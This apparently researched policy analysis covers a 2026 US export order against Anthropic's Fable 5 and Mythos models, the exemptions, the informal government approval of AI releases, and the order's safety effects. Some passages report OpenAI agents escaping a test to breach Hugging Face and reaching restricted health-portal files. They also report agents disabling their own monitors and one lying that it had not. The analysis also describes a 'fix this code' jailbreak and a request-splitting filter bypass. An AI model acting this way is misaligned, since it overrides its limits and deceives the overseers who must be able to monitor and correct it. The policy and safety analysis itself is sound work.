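The listing also disrupted work on technical standards, the shared specifications that let a phone from one company use a network built by another. Engineers from competing companies write these standards together in international bodies, and Huawei's engineers took part. Suppose an engineer from an American chip company wants a 5G standard to include her method for saving battery power, so she has to explain it to the group. If her explanation includes technology covered by the export regulations and a Huawei engineer is listening, she may have exported that technology to Huawei without a licence.

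The first temporary licence protected such work for 5G only. The Bureau of Industry and Security removed that protection in August 2019 because it thought the existing regulations were enough. It posted an advisory opinion explaining that information available to the public without restriction was outside export control, but later rescinded the opinion and took it off its website. A rule of June 2020 then let companies share low-level technology with Huawei in a "standards organization". The bureau's *Authorization of Certain Items to Entities on the Entity List* (2022) recounts these steps.

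The bureau received 22 relevant comments on the June 2020 rule. All were broadly supportive, but most warned that companies were still unsure what they could do. The exemption covered only Huawei and its affiliates, and other listed companies might also be taking part. Standards bodies generally do not know which company a participant works for, so the Californian engineer could not check whether any were. Anthropic faced a similar problem in 2026, when it could not tell which of its users were foreign.

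The bureau took 27 months to respond. In September 2022 it extended the exemption to other companies on the Entity List and added some software and encryption technology, provided that the participants intended to publish the standard. But the exemption lifted only the licence requirements under one section of the regulations. Since June 2020 the bureau had listed more than 400 organisations under other sections, so the engineer now needed to know which section each listed company in the room came under.

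In July 2024, five years and two months after the Huawei listing, the bureau stopped adjusting the exemption and removed such releases from export control altogether (Arnold & Porter, *Commerce Department, BIS Issues New Rule To Help Safeguard U.S. Role*, 2024). Explaining the rule, the bureau acknowledged that American companies had "stopped sharing information and data" in standards bodies, and that some of those bodies had come to see the United States as a poor place to meet (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024). It concluded that the security threat from losing American influence over standards "far outweighs" the risk of sharing low-level technology.

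The bureau did not count the meetings companies missed or the proposals they withheld, and it relied partly on comments from companies that wanted looser controls. But an agency has little reason to exaggerate the harm from its own rules, so its admission is fairly strong evidence. In May 2019, the IEEE, an engineering association, had also announced limits on Huawei's participation. Apart from those limits, the uncertainty mostly silenced American engineers in discussions that Huawei could still attend.

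The repair took so long largely because each earlier exemption depended on facts that an engineer could not find out during a meeting. A company that risks a criminal penalty won't use an exemption unless it is sure it qualifies. The 2024 rule solved this by basing the exemption on the activity, which the engineer could see for herself, instead of on the other people in the room.

### The Affiliates Rule and the difference between suspension and repeal

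A government can also suspend a restriction but leave it in the regulations. The Affiliates Rule of September 2025, which covers companies at least half owned by listed ones, has been suspended for over a year. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) explains that the rule adds together the stakes of listed owners. If one listed company owns 30 percent of a Malaysian firm and another owns 25 percent, the rule covers the firm.

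The Bureau of Industry and Security suspended the rule for one year on 10 November 2025, after which the rule would return automatically. On 5 November 2026, four days before the suspension was due to run out, the bureau filed *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), which extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. The bureau had still not considered the public comments on the rule and left them for later rulemakings.

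An exporter therefore has to plan for a rule that binds nobody. Suppose it would cost an exporter $200,000 to investigate who owns its customers, and that being unprepared when the rule returned would cost it $1 million in delayed shipments. The investigation is worth the money when

1,000,000p > 200,000

p > 0.20

where p is the probability that the rule returns. If the bureau had repealed the rule, p would be close to zero, and most exporters would save the money. Under a suspension, p might easily be 30 or 50 percent, so the exporter pays for the investigation. It may also have to repeat part of the work before each new deadline, because companies change hands.

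Miller & Chevalier call the pause a valuable window in which exporters can review their procedures. That is a fair description of a one-year pause with a known end date, but a two-month extension announced four days in advance is much less useful for planning. It is more useful to a government negotiating with China, because that government can threaten to let the rule return without writing a new one.

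Repeal would not fully protect exporters either, since the bureau can issue a new rule without notice. But the bureau would have to act to bring the restriction back, whereas a suspended rule returns unless somebody stops it.

The bureau left exporters even less certain about the AI Diffusion Rule, the previous administration's worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and some AI model weights. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the bureau announced that it was rescinding the rule. It stopped enforcing the rule but did not remove it from the regulations. More than a year later, companies were still relying on the bureau's promise not to enforce it. The chip rule of November 2026 removed the entry for model weights.

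| How the measure ends | Position afterwards | What brings the restriction back | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| An exemption expires | The restriction applies again | Nothing more is needed | Huawei network maintenance, August 2020 |
| Suspension | The restriction stays in the regulations without effect | The end of the suspension | Affiliates Rule |
| Non-enforcement | The restriction is still law | A decision to enforce it | AI Diffusion Rule |
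| Withdrawal | No restriction | A new letter | Anthropic's models, June 2026 |
| Repeal | No restriction | A new rule | Standards work, July 2024 |

### The AI order ended, but approval spread

Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement on Anthropic's models by letter but kept the right to reimpose it. Over the same weeks, the government began to influence when other models came out and who could use them first.

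The formal basis for this is an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, ten days before Lutnick's first letter to Anthropic. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) reports that the White House withdrew an earlier draft on 21 May, after the president reportedly worried that it would hold American companies back in competition with Chinese rivals. Under that draft, the government would reportedly have asked developers to share their models for up to 90 days before release.

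The final text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is Executive Order 14409. It gave officials 60 days to set up a voluntary process with three parts:

1. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking abilities. Developers can ask whether a model under development qualifies.
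2. A developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government work together to choose the trusted partners who get early access.

The order rules out using this process to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*, written on the day of the signing, concluded that developers still controlled when they released their models and that the government had no veto. However, the law firm warned that the voluntary terms could become conditions in government purchasing and other contracts.

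The pressure came sooner than that, and from export law. The disclaimer limits only its own section of the order, and another clause preserves agencies' existing powers, so Lutnick could restrict Anthropic's models without breaching the order. A developer could not have sued to enforce the disclaimer anyway, because the order creates no enforceable rights against the government.

#### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

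OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, the day Lutnick exempted the first users of Mythos 5. At the government's request, it instead gave the model only to a small group of trusted partners and shared their names with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and promised to work with the government towards a general release. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) quotes these statements and an 8 July Axios report that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. The limited preview lasted about two weeks.

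Officials also gained influence over the lists of early users. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a CNBC report of 17 July, which was based on two people familiar with the matter. Anthropic and OpenAI had each chosen who could use their most capable cybersecurity models, but according to the report, the government now had to approve both companies' lists of partners. The White House described participation as voluntary, which CNBC's sources disputed. According to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026), about 100 organisations had access by early August, and the government had published no criteria for choosing them.

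The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes earlier agreements under which Anthropic and OpenAI gave a federal standards agency access to major new models for testing before and after release. In the summer of 2026, officials also began to affect the release date and the choice of customers.

#### The unpublished framework

On 3 August, two days after the deadline in the executive order, an official confirmed that the framework was final and that the White House would discuss it with companies the next day (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026). The official gave no details. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it.

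Five Democratic senators wrote to the administration the same day and asked for an unclassified answer within 30 days. Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026) lists their questions. They wanted to know:

- what standards officials use to decide that a model is too risky;
- which legal powers they intend to use, and which agencies decide;
- how a company can challenge a restriction;
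- how officials will tell an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable danger;
- how they will avoid driving customers towards Chinese models.

Five weeks later the framework was still secret, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). By then a coalition from the left and the right was calling for its publication. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, noted that only big companies had read it and that the preview had largely left out open-source developers. A small developer can ask the government whether its model is covered but cannot work out the answer in advance. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, wrote that in mid-October outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

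Some secrecy is easy to defend, because publishing a hacking test would help developers train a model to look weak on it and might show attackers what officials fear most. De Mooy accepts that parts of the test should be classified, but points out that the encryption controls combined secret assessment methods with a public limit on key length, so a company could tell whether it needed a licence. A comparable limit for AI would be harder to write, because no single number describes how well a model can hack. But the government could at least publish how long a review can last and what happens when the time runs out. The executive order allows up to 30 days of access, but doesn't make clear when the 30 days begin or whether officials can extend them.

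#### Whether this is licensing

The administration says developers take part voluntarily, so the government has no approval to grant or refuse. The text of the order supports this. No statute required OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6. The government had made a request, and a company may have good reasons of its own to accept one. Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos Preview in April without any order. A developer that fears misuse may welcome a second opinion, and may also want to share the blame if something goes wrong.

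Adam Conner wrote both the October article and the analysis for the Center for American Progress, a progressive research organisation that regularly criticises President Trump. He calls the result "the functional equivalent of a licensing regime" and argues that several steps combined to create it. The government now sets the standards for a release, chooses the early users and tells companies when they can open a model to the public, and the order on Anthropic gave every other developer a reason to agree. Conner concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same.

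The law forbids selling a drug or an aircraft without a license, but nothing in the executive order would have stopped OpenAI from launching GPT-5.6 if it had refused to limit the model. Lutnick could still have sent OpenAI the same kind of letter he had sent Anthropic two weeks earlier. In July, Kessler told Congress that companies knew the bureau had such tools. Lutnick had also described his department's work on Fable 5 as helping to "analyze and approve" it, which is hard to reconcile with a process that grants no approvals.

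The administration is therefore right about the law, but its critics are closer to the truth about how the largest developers have to behave. The evidence is still thin, because it comes mainly from two companies in one summer, and nobody outside the talks knows whether OpenAI would have agreed without Anthropic's example. In one respect the arrangement is worse for a developer than a formal licence. An applicant for an export licence gets a decision, but a developer that receives an informal request has, like TP-Link, no refusal to appeal and no document that a court could examine.

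### Whether temporary measures persist

One summer is too short to show whether officials will keep approving releases, but earlier temporary measures give some idea of what to expect. The legal scholar Jacob Gersen argued in *Temporary Legislation* (2007) that legislatures should generally prefer temporary laws when they respond to newly recognised risks. Legislators know little at first, and an expiry date makes them decide again when they know more. It also requires supporters to assemble a majority to keep the law, instead of leaving opponents to assemble one to repeal it.

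In practice, expiry dates have a mixed record. The Patriot Act, passed weeks after the September 11 attacks in 2001, set 16 surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005. Congress extended them briefly, then made 14 permanent in 2006. It extended the other two several more times before they lapsed in 2020.

US export controls relied on a temporary measure for 17 years. The law behind them lapsed in August 2001, and President George W. Bush declared a national emergency to keep the regulations in force. The legal notes to the Bureau of Industry and Security's first Huawei licence trace that emergency through to August 2018, when Congress passed the permanent law that Lutnick later used. Presidents renewed the emergency every year. Few people would describe export licensing in 2015 as an emergency, but renewing the declaration took one signature, and letting it lapse would have removed the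 system's main legal basis.

How long a temporary measure lasts depends less on its expiry date than on how readily officials renew it. If they renew it with probability r each time it comes up, it lasts on average

1 / (1 − r)

periods. A one-year measure lasts two years on average if officials renew it half the time, but ten years if they renew it 90 percent of the time. A short period helps only if somebody seriously reconsiders the measure when it ends.

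Renewals can also lead to bargaining. The tax scholar Rebecca Kysar argued in *The Sun Also Rises* (2006) that expiring tax breaks give interest groups a reason to lobby legislators repeatedly. The Affiliates Rule has become part of a similar negotiation, but between governments.

Some emergency measures end quickly. The laptop ban ended within four months, the letters to the chip-design companies within six weeks, and the order on Anthropic within 18 days. People tend to remember the measures that stayed and forget those that didn't, so famous examples make lasting measures seem more common than they are. Each of these three short-lived restrictions did obvious harm to large companies or many travellers, who could tell officials exactly what they had lost and what would satisfy them. The damage to standards work, by contrast, was spread across many companies and hard to measure, and it lasted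 five years.

The approval of AI releases is more like the second kind. A two-week delay costs a large developer some revenue, which it may accept in return for good relations with the government and early knowledge of the rules. Smaller developers and organisations left off the list of early users lose the most, and they may not know that officials considered them at all. The practice also has no expiry date. Congress can let a statute lapse, and a president must renew an emergency each year to keep it in force, but officials can keep making informal requests for as long as companies agree to them.

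## Effects on AI safety

A government might accept weak legal grounds and lingering controls if a broad restriction made AI much safer. Whether it does depends on the danger. Customers can misuse a model, thieves can steal its weights, the model can cause harm without being asked to, and the people who keep access can use it to gain power over everyone else. The table rates how well a ban on access, and then exemptions for trusted partners, would address each danger.

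| Danger | How far a ban on access reduces it | How far exemptions bring it back |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse by customers | A lot, unless another model will do | A little, unless partners get a much more dangerous model |
| Theft of weights | A little | Hardly at all, if partners use the model remotely |
| Harm by a model acting on its own | A little, since the developer can still run it | Partly, through agents on partners' systems |
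| Abuse of power by those who keep access | Completely, but only if nobody keeps access | They create most of it |

### Misuse by customers

Some customers misuse AI models. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, cites Anthropic's account of a Chinese state-sponsored group that used a commercially available model to automate most of the work of attacking about thirty targets in late 2025. If a developer takes such a model offline, attackers lose access within hours and turn to the next best one, so the gain in safety is the difference between what they can do with the two models. Anthropic's tests showed no such difference for the bypass that prompted the June order, though the bypass's severity is disputed.

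In one respect, the restriction's excessive breadth made it more effective. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, points out that the order did not stop an American from questioning the model and forwarding the answers abroad. Foreign spies lost that route because Anthropic also shut out Americans, which Lutnick had not required. A future order might be narrower in practice, since Anthropic has changed its privacy policy to say it may collect users' nationality, according to the law firm HSF Kramer.

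When a government exempts trusted partners from a ban on an AI model, few criminals regain access. Suppose 10 million people use a public model and one in 100,000 of them, or 100 people, would use it for a serious crime. The government bans the model and then exempts 100 organisations with 500 users each. At the same rate, the expected number of criminals among those 50,000 users is 0.5, and screening should lower it further.

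But partners may get a version with fewer safeguards, as they did with Mythos 5, so one criminal among them can do more damage. If that damage were 200 times as great, the exemptions would bring back as much expected harm as the ban removed:

0.5 × 200 = 100

The partners' passwords matter as well, because an outsider who steals one gets the same access.

### Theft of the weights

A ban on access leaves the weights on the developer's computers, where a thief can still try to copy them. Customers could also reach Fable 5 through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Shutting the model down there might have left fewer places to steal it from, but only if the companies deleted their copies, which a licence requirement does not oblige them to do.

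The order reduced the number of insiders who could reach the weights, because it covered Anthropic's foreign employees. But nationality is a poor predictor of who would steal the weights, since a foreign intelligence service can also bribe or blackmail an American. Better security inside the company would protect the weights from both foreign and American insiders.

A ban is more effective against distillation, because others can't keep copying a model once they stop receiving its answers. Exemptions make distillation possible again only for organisations that the developer knows by name and can monitor.

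### Models that act on their own

Exempting trusted partners does little about the risk from a model that its developer runs internally, because the developer never loses access. That risk comes mainly from agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, using tools such as a web browser.

OpenAI had several such cases in 2026. In June one of its agents reached restricted files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *OpenAI Breached Australia's Government Health Portal, PM Albanese Calls It 'Unacceptable'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that OpenAI said the agent had seen aggregate data and file names but no patient records, and that the company told the Australian government about the incident on 10 September. Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) puts the delay at nearly three months.

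In July a group of agents escaped from a controlled hacking test and broke into Hugging Face, an online library of AI models and datasets. OpenAI did not know until a week later, Fortune (2026) reported. Its staff had seen warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Around the end of May, an internal team noticed agents going online without permission. On 27 June a security tool flagged suspicious activity, and the staff on call decided they did not need to stop the test.

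By then Fable 5 had been offline for 15 days. The government was using its strongest measure against a model that customers wanted mainly for coding, while agents inside another company were already ignoring their limits. An export order could not easily have covered those agents, because a developer that runs a model on its own computers with American staff exports nothing.

In October, two OpenAI agents disabled or weakened monitoring while doing internal coding work, and one told a programmer it had not done so. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that the company could not tell whether the agents had followed instructions too eagerly or tended to evade monitoring.

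Congress could write a power that covers internal use. With such a power, officials could have ordered OpenAI to stop its test after the 27 June alert, but only if someone had told them about it, and the staff who saw the alert did not think it was serious. Le360's *OpenAI tightens AI safety controls after agents escape security test* (2026) reports that OpenAI later slowed some of its training and tightened its controls, citing the July incident and the rapid progress of its newest models. OpenAI also asked two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to study the incident, but limited them to the events of 7 to 13 July, so they did not cover the earlier warnings.

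A ban on customer access reduces this danger somewhat, because customers also run agents and any of those agents could misbehave. Exempting partners restores some of that risk. Mythos 5's partners included operators of critical infrastructure, where a misbehaving agent could do more damage than in most offices.

### Abuse of power by those who keep access

Exemptions could let some organisations use a model to dominate others, which nobody could do if the restriction applied to everyone. An organisation that has Mythos 5 can use it to search for flaws in the software of rivals that don't have it. Lutnick's list of exempt institutions included government agencies, and the public could not see the list or the reasons for it.

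The power to grant exemptions also gives the government power over the developer. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance. A company that needs the same government's permission to sell its main product will find it harder to refuse again. RUSI argues that, without a common standard, each developer has to negotiate alone, and the R Street Institute warns that any administration can now use such an order against a company it finds inconvenient. In *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5 export controls*, a forum post he labels low-confidence, Arel (2026) describes developers' bargaining power with the state as one of the main ways he had seen for AI to go well, and thinks Anthropic's dispute with the military has made it less likely.

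Supporters of government control can reply that Anthropic had held much of this power before. In the spring it chose who could use Mythos, and voters had no say. Days before the order, Dario Amodei wrote that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessment found unacceptable risks. But he also asked for protection against political favouritism, as Rozenshtein notes, and Lutnick's letters included none.

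Partners probably couldn't gain much in the four days between the exemption and the end of the order. The danger grows with time, so the government's continued approval of early users is more worrying than the June list was.

### Time to repair the safeguards

Defenders of the order say it gained time. According to CyberScoop, officials reasoned that if researchers in America could bypass Fable 5's safeguards, foreign adversaries could too. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, written by an export lawyer, calls a fast and sweeping suspension the conservative choice on one reading of the case, with officials stopping access first and judging the technical merits later.

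The technique was simple. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's paper at Anthropic's request and describes the technique in her company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers gave code containing flaws, some of them planted, to Fable 5. The model refused to "review the code for security issues" but complied when asked to "fix this code". The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that test the repairs.

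*'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026) explains why a model's ability to fix code could worry an official. A model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so an attacker can use the repaired code to learn where the flaw was.

Because the requests were ordinary defensive ones, Moussouris concluded that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would make the model worse at defence. The new classifier blocks the technique almost every time, but she was right about the drawback. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* (2026), from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports complaints that the returned model restricted coding tasks more tightly and blocked basic biology questions.

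Anthropic could have trained the same classifier while Fable 5 stayed online. The shutdown added protection in the meantime and probably made the work more urgent. The value of that protection depends on how dangerous the bypass was, and the government has published no evidence that an attacker had used the bypass.

### A head start for defenders

Early access can make everyone safer if defenders use it to find and fix flaws before attackers get an equally good tool. Anthropic had already arranged such early access, giving selected organisations Mythos Preview in April, about two months before the public got Fable 5.

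The order interrupted that arrangement by taking Mythos 5 away from all its users for two weeks. An exemption then returned it to the approved organisations five days before Fable 5 came back. Five days is a short head start for a bank that has to test every repair before installing it. If the same exemption had been in place on 12 June, the approved organisations would have had Mythos 5 for 19 days while the public had no access to Fable 5.

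### Leverage to obtain testing

A government that can take a product offline can also ask for things a developer might otherwise refuse. A senior White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Fox Business reported that another official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness".

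Anthropic promised to give government testers earlier access, to share its reports on malicious users with the government before publishing them, and to join a government clearing house for software vulnerabilities. HSF Kramer suggests that other businesses may do better by negotiating, as Anthropic did, than by suing.

Anthropic had already cooperated on testing, so it would probably have made some of these promises anyway. Officials also used their leverage to get only what they asked for, which mostly concerned hacking by users. The government's main test under the June executive order measures how well a model can hack. Testing before release can miss an agent that weakens its monitoring during ordinary office work, and it comes too late if a model has already done harm inside the company.

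### Safety staff and testers locked out

The order shut out some of the people who could have repaired the safeguards. In the month before the launch, Anthropic had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards. Any of them who were neither US citizens nor green card holders lost access to the model. Britain's AI Security Institute had to stop its tests.

The number of employees affected is uncertain. Arel has seen estimates that between 30 and 70 percent of Anthropic's staff are foreign, but he does not say who made them or whether they count green card holders, whom the order exempted. Nobody has published how many safety projects stopped. The new classifier was ready by 30 June, so the lockout did not prevent the most urgent repair. During the lockout, American colleagues could legally keep working on the models, and foreign staff could use older ones.

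The loss would matter more in a longer ban. RUSI found that independent testers need more access as models become more sophisticated, particularly to help developers find jailbreaks. A tester waiting for a licence can't help with that, and after a few months the developer may be relying on tests of a version it no longer uses.

Arel also worries that the order slowed Anthropic, which he considers the developer most careful about safety, and so reduced its lead over rivals. Anthropic could have used that lead to slow down later, when its models became more dangerous. This argument depends on Anthropic being as careful as Arel thinks and being willing to give up its lead. Because the order restrained only Anthropic, its competitors could use the 18 days to catch up, so even someone who wants all frontier development to slow down has less reason to welcome the delay.

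### Defenders deprived

Moussouris argued that the order took away the best tools for repairing software and did nothing to impede attackers. Security teams find flaws, fix them and test the repairs every day, and she said that helping with this work is the most valuable thing a model can do for defence. She had seen a similar mistake before, as a member of the American expert group that helped renegotiate the Wassenaar controls on hacking tools. She also sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the order. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026).

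Security professionals made the same case in an open letter, which had about 100 signatures by 15 June. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised it, and people from Nvidia, Google, Adobe and Sophos signed. They wrote that Anthropic's strongest models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good at these tasks", and that other models could do similar reviews.

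That last argument weakens their complaint. If GPT-5.5 could do the same work, a defender who lost Fable 5 could use it instead, just as an attacker could. So the order probably made little difference to either side for ordinary repairs, beyond the trouble of switching.

Shutting down Mythos 5 took an unusually strong tool from defenders but not from most attackers, because only selected partners had access to it. Kahn reports that Mythos was the first model to complete both of the practice networks on which Britain's institute tests hacking ability, and that it could combine several flaws into a whole attack. The order did stop any misuse by a partner, such as the South Korean company that officials suspected, but officials could have excluded a suspect company by name.

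### Whether people still report flaws

Amazon's researchers found a bypass and reported it to Anthropic, as security researchers are supposed to do, and the product then became unavailable worldwide. Researchers who find another bypass may hesitate to report it, especially if their employer uses the model or has invested in its developer. Developers may also become less willing to let outsiders examine their models, or to describe a model's dangers as openly as Anthropic described those of Mythos.

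The treatment of Moussouris could add to this reluctance. Kahn describes an Axios report in which a source familiar with the administration's thinking said officials viewed her as a "radical Democrat". The source suggested that Anthropic's decision to consult her had worsened the dispute. Experts who expect officials to judge their politics may decline to review the next report.

The order could also have the opposite effect and encourage people to find and report flaws. Researchers now know that officials take jailbreaks seriously, and developers have a stronger reason to find flaws before the government hears of them. Competitors also have a reason to report flaws, although they might exaggerate them to get a rival's product shut down.

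No published figures settle the matter. Neither Anthropic nor the government has released the number of jailbreak reports before and after the order. Even a monthly count would be hard to interpret, because Anthropic announced a new programme on 30 June for researchers to submit jailbreaks of Fable 5, and a new channel usually brings in more reports. Anthropic is also working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks. Useful data would include each report's severity and whether the researcher went first to the developer or to the government.

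### Where the users went

People who lose access to a model may switch to one with fewer safeguards. Anyone can download GLM-5.2 for free and run it on their own computer, where no developer can monitor them or cut them off. If a ban drives a would-be attacker from Fable 5 to GLM-5.2, it removes a chance of catching the attacker.

The best data on switching come from OpenRouter, and they suggest that the ban was only part of the cause. GLM's share rose to 6.7 percent in June, while Anthropic's fell by 1.5 or 3.1 percentage points, depending on the starting week. Even if every lost point went to GLM, that accounts for only

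1.5 / 6.7 ≈ 22 percent

3.1 / 6.7 ≈ 46 percent

of GLM's new share. These are net figures, so they could hide customers who left Anthropic while others arrived.

Daily figures in *Quantitative Analysis* also suggest that the new product drove the rise in GLM traffic. Developers sent the older GLM-5.1 about 63 billion tokens (words or parts of words) a day before the shutdown, and between 36 and 50 billion a day from 13 to 15 June, the first three days after it. GLM traffic jumped to 262 billion tokens on 16 June, the day GLM-5.2 first appeared in the data. If the ban alone had driven users to GLM, the rise should have begun by Monday 15 June.

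Chinese open models were growing quickly before any of this. Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* reports that they rose from about 2 percent of OpenRouter's usage in mid-2025 to more than 50 percent a year later, growing especially fast from March 2026. MarketScale attributes the shift among businesses largely to rising prices for American models. It also cites figures showing that Anthropic still ranked ahead of the Chinese developer DeepSeek in June on Vercel, another service that connects companies to many models.

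Concern about data security has kept some American companies, particularly in banking and cybersecurity, away from GLM-5.2, according to The Standard's *A new inexpensive Chinese AI model is catching up*. The effect on safety depends mainly on how many of the people who switched wanted help with an attack, and these figures don't count them separately from ordinary programmers.

### Allies that build their own models

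The order showed foreign governments that they could lose an American model overnight. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, saw a conflict between the order and the government's programme to promote American AI exports. In Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026), he said the strategy behind that programme was "no longer relevant to decision makers". CEPA, a research institute on relations between America and Europe, writes that the order angered Europeans while Chinese competitors gained ground.

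RUSI describes two ways other countries may respond. Richer ones may build their own frontier models. A group of companies including BAE Systems and Thales UK has announced plans for a "fully sovereign" British model, and the European Commission has proposed measures to support AI development in Europe. Countries that can't afford this may rely more on open models. Singapore's national programme, for example, already builds on Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba.

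Such plans take months to prepare, so the order may have strengthened them but probably didn't cause them. No published data link any particular government's decision to the events of June. Fortune (2026) reports only that some experts think American policies, including the controls on Fable 5, sometimes help China.

The effect on safety could go either way. More frontier developers would mean more companies racing each other and more sets of weights to protect. But a British model with good safeguards would be no more dangerous than an American one, and an ally with its own model would be less exposed to US decisions about access. A shift to open models is harder to defend on safety grounds, because no government or developer can withdraw them once a flaw appears.

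### A safety pause that stopped safety work

The American pause on gain-of-function research is the closest earlier case of a safety measure that stopped safety work. It lasted 38 months, from October 2014 to December 2017. Of the 21 projects it stopped, 10 received exceptions and 11 did not. If those 11 stood still throughout, researchers lost

11 × 38 = 418 project-months

or about 35 years of funded work. The true figure may be lower, since some grants would have ended anyway, but the 10 exempted projects also lost time while they waited.

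Some of this work was meant to protect people. Ordinary mice do not catch MERS, a respiratory disease that has killed about a third of known patients. The virologist Ralph Baric, at the University of North Carolina, was adapting the virus to infect mice so that he could test drugs and vaccines on them. The pause covered his work because it applied to any experiment that might make MERS more harmful in mammals. Officials later let some work on MERS in animals resume.

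To get an exception, researchers had to stop first and then show that their project was urgently necessary. That would be hard to show for useful but slow work, such as a study that might lead to a vaccine in ten years. Nobody knows whether the pause prevented an accident, so nobody can say whether it was worth the lost work.

The comparison with June 2026 is imperfect because the virus researchers' own experiments were the danger, whereas Lutnick was worried about Anthropic's customers. The comparison fits the OpenAI agents better. If officials had responded to the October cases by forbidding developers to run any agent that tries to disable its monitoring, the ban would also have stopped engineers from provoking that behaviour in sealed tests to see whether their monitors catch it.

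President Trump's executive order of 5 May 2025 started a second pause on virus research. It suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function work until officials had written a new policy, which was due within 120 days. Leaders of the National Institutes of Health paused the full list of possible projects instead of the shorter list their staff had drawn up. The full list included dozens of projects, some of them on tuberculosis, which kills more than a million people a year. The deadline passed in early September 2025 without a new policy.

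## Writing an emergency order with its exemptions ready

An official who has one afternoon to write an order will leave things out, so most of the text should be drafted in advance. Lutnick's first letter to Anthropic had no clause for foreign employees, no grace period, no test for lifting the restriction and no end date. None of these provisions depended on what Amazon had found, and a government lawyer could have drafted them all months earlier.

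The procedure below has four decision points. It is for a model that people use remotely, where the developer can shut out users within hours.

| Time | Decision | Evidence | Who decides | Sign that it is going wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First six hours | Block one ability, suspend the model, or do neither | A second team repeats the finding and tries it on rival models | The Commerce Secretary, advised by CAISI | The draft describes the users instead of the dangerous ability |
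| Day 3 | Keep, narrow or widen the order | Attempts to get round the block; the developer's logs; a severity score | The Secretary, with written advice from CAISI and an outside evaluator | Engineers who could repair the model are waiting for permission |
| Day 14 | Whether the evidence still supports the order | The whole file, including its secret parts | A reviewer from outside the department | The government's reasons have changed since the first day |
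| Day 30 | Let the order lapse or issue a new one | New tests on the repaired model | The Secretary, who must sign a new finding and inform Congress | The case for renewal repeats the evidence from the first day |

Four exemptions apply from the first minute:

- **Repair.** Anyone the developer employs or hires to fix the problem can use the model, whatever their nationality.
- **Safety testing.** CAISI, Britain's AI Security Institute and any evaluator already under contract can keep testing.
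- **Vulnerability reporting.** Anyone can send details of a flaw to the company that can fix it, to the developer or to the government.
- **Security.** The developer's own staff can use the model to watch for misuse and protect the weights.

### An invented case

Suppose an American company has released a model called Heron. At nine on a Tuesday morning, a university team reports that Heron can write working attacks on the controllers that run pumps in water systems. The government has said publicly that it will issue an order if a model succeeds in at least a quarter of attempts at a dangerous task that rival models can't do. By one o'clock, CAISI has repeated the test. Heron succeeds in 6 of 20 attempts, and two rival models succeed in none.

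At three o'clock the Secretary orders the company to block requests about this kind of control software for every user, American or foreign. She can be this specific because the testers know which requests produce the attacks. If they didn't, she would suspend the whole model until day 3 and use the time to find out.

Heron answers 20 million requests a day, and 100,000 of them concern control software. The company's filter catches 98 percent of those and wrongly blocks 1 percent of the rest, so each day it blocks

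0.98 × 100,000 + 0.01 × 19,900,000 = 297,000

requests, or about 1.5 percent of the total. A suspension would block all 20 million. But if attackers send 50 of the requests about control software, the filter misses one of them a day on average. The Secretary accepts this because most of Heron's attacks fail and water companies can run their pumps by hand for a few days. If Heron had been helping people make a dangerous virus, one miss a day would be too many and she would suspend it.

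By Friday, testers have beaten the filter by splitting a request into parts that each look harmless, so the Secretary widens the order to all of Heron's cybersecurity work. She also lets 30 water companies and controller makers use the unfiltered model, because they need to find and repair the flaws it can exploit. According to the developer's logs, 11 accounts had asked about the controllers before the order. Nine belong to water companies, and the developer suspends the other two.

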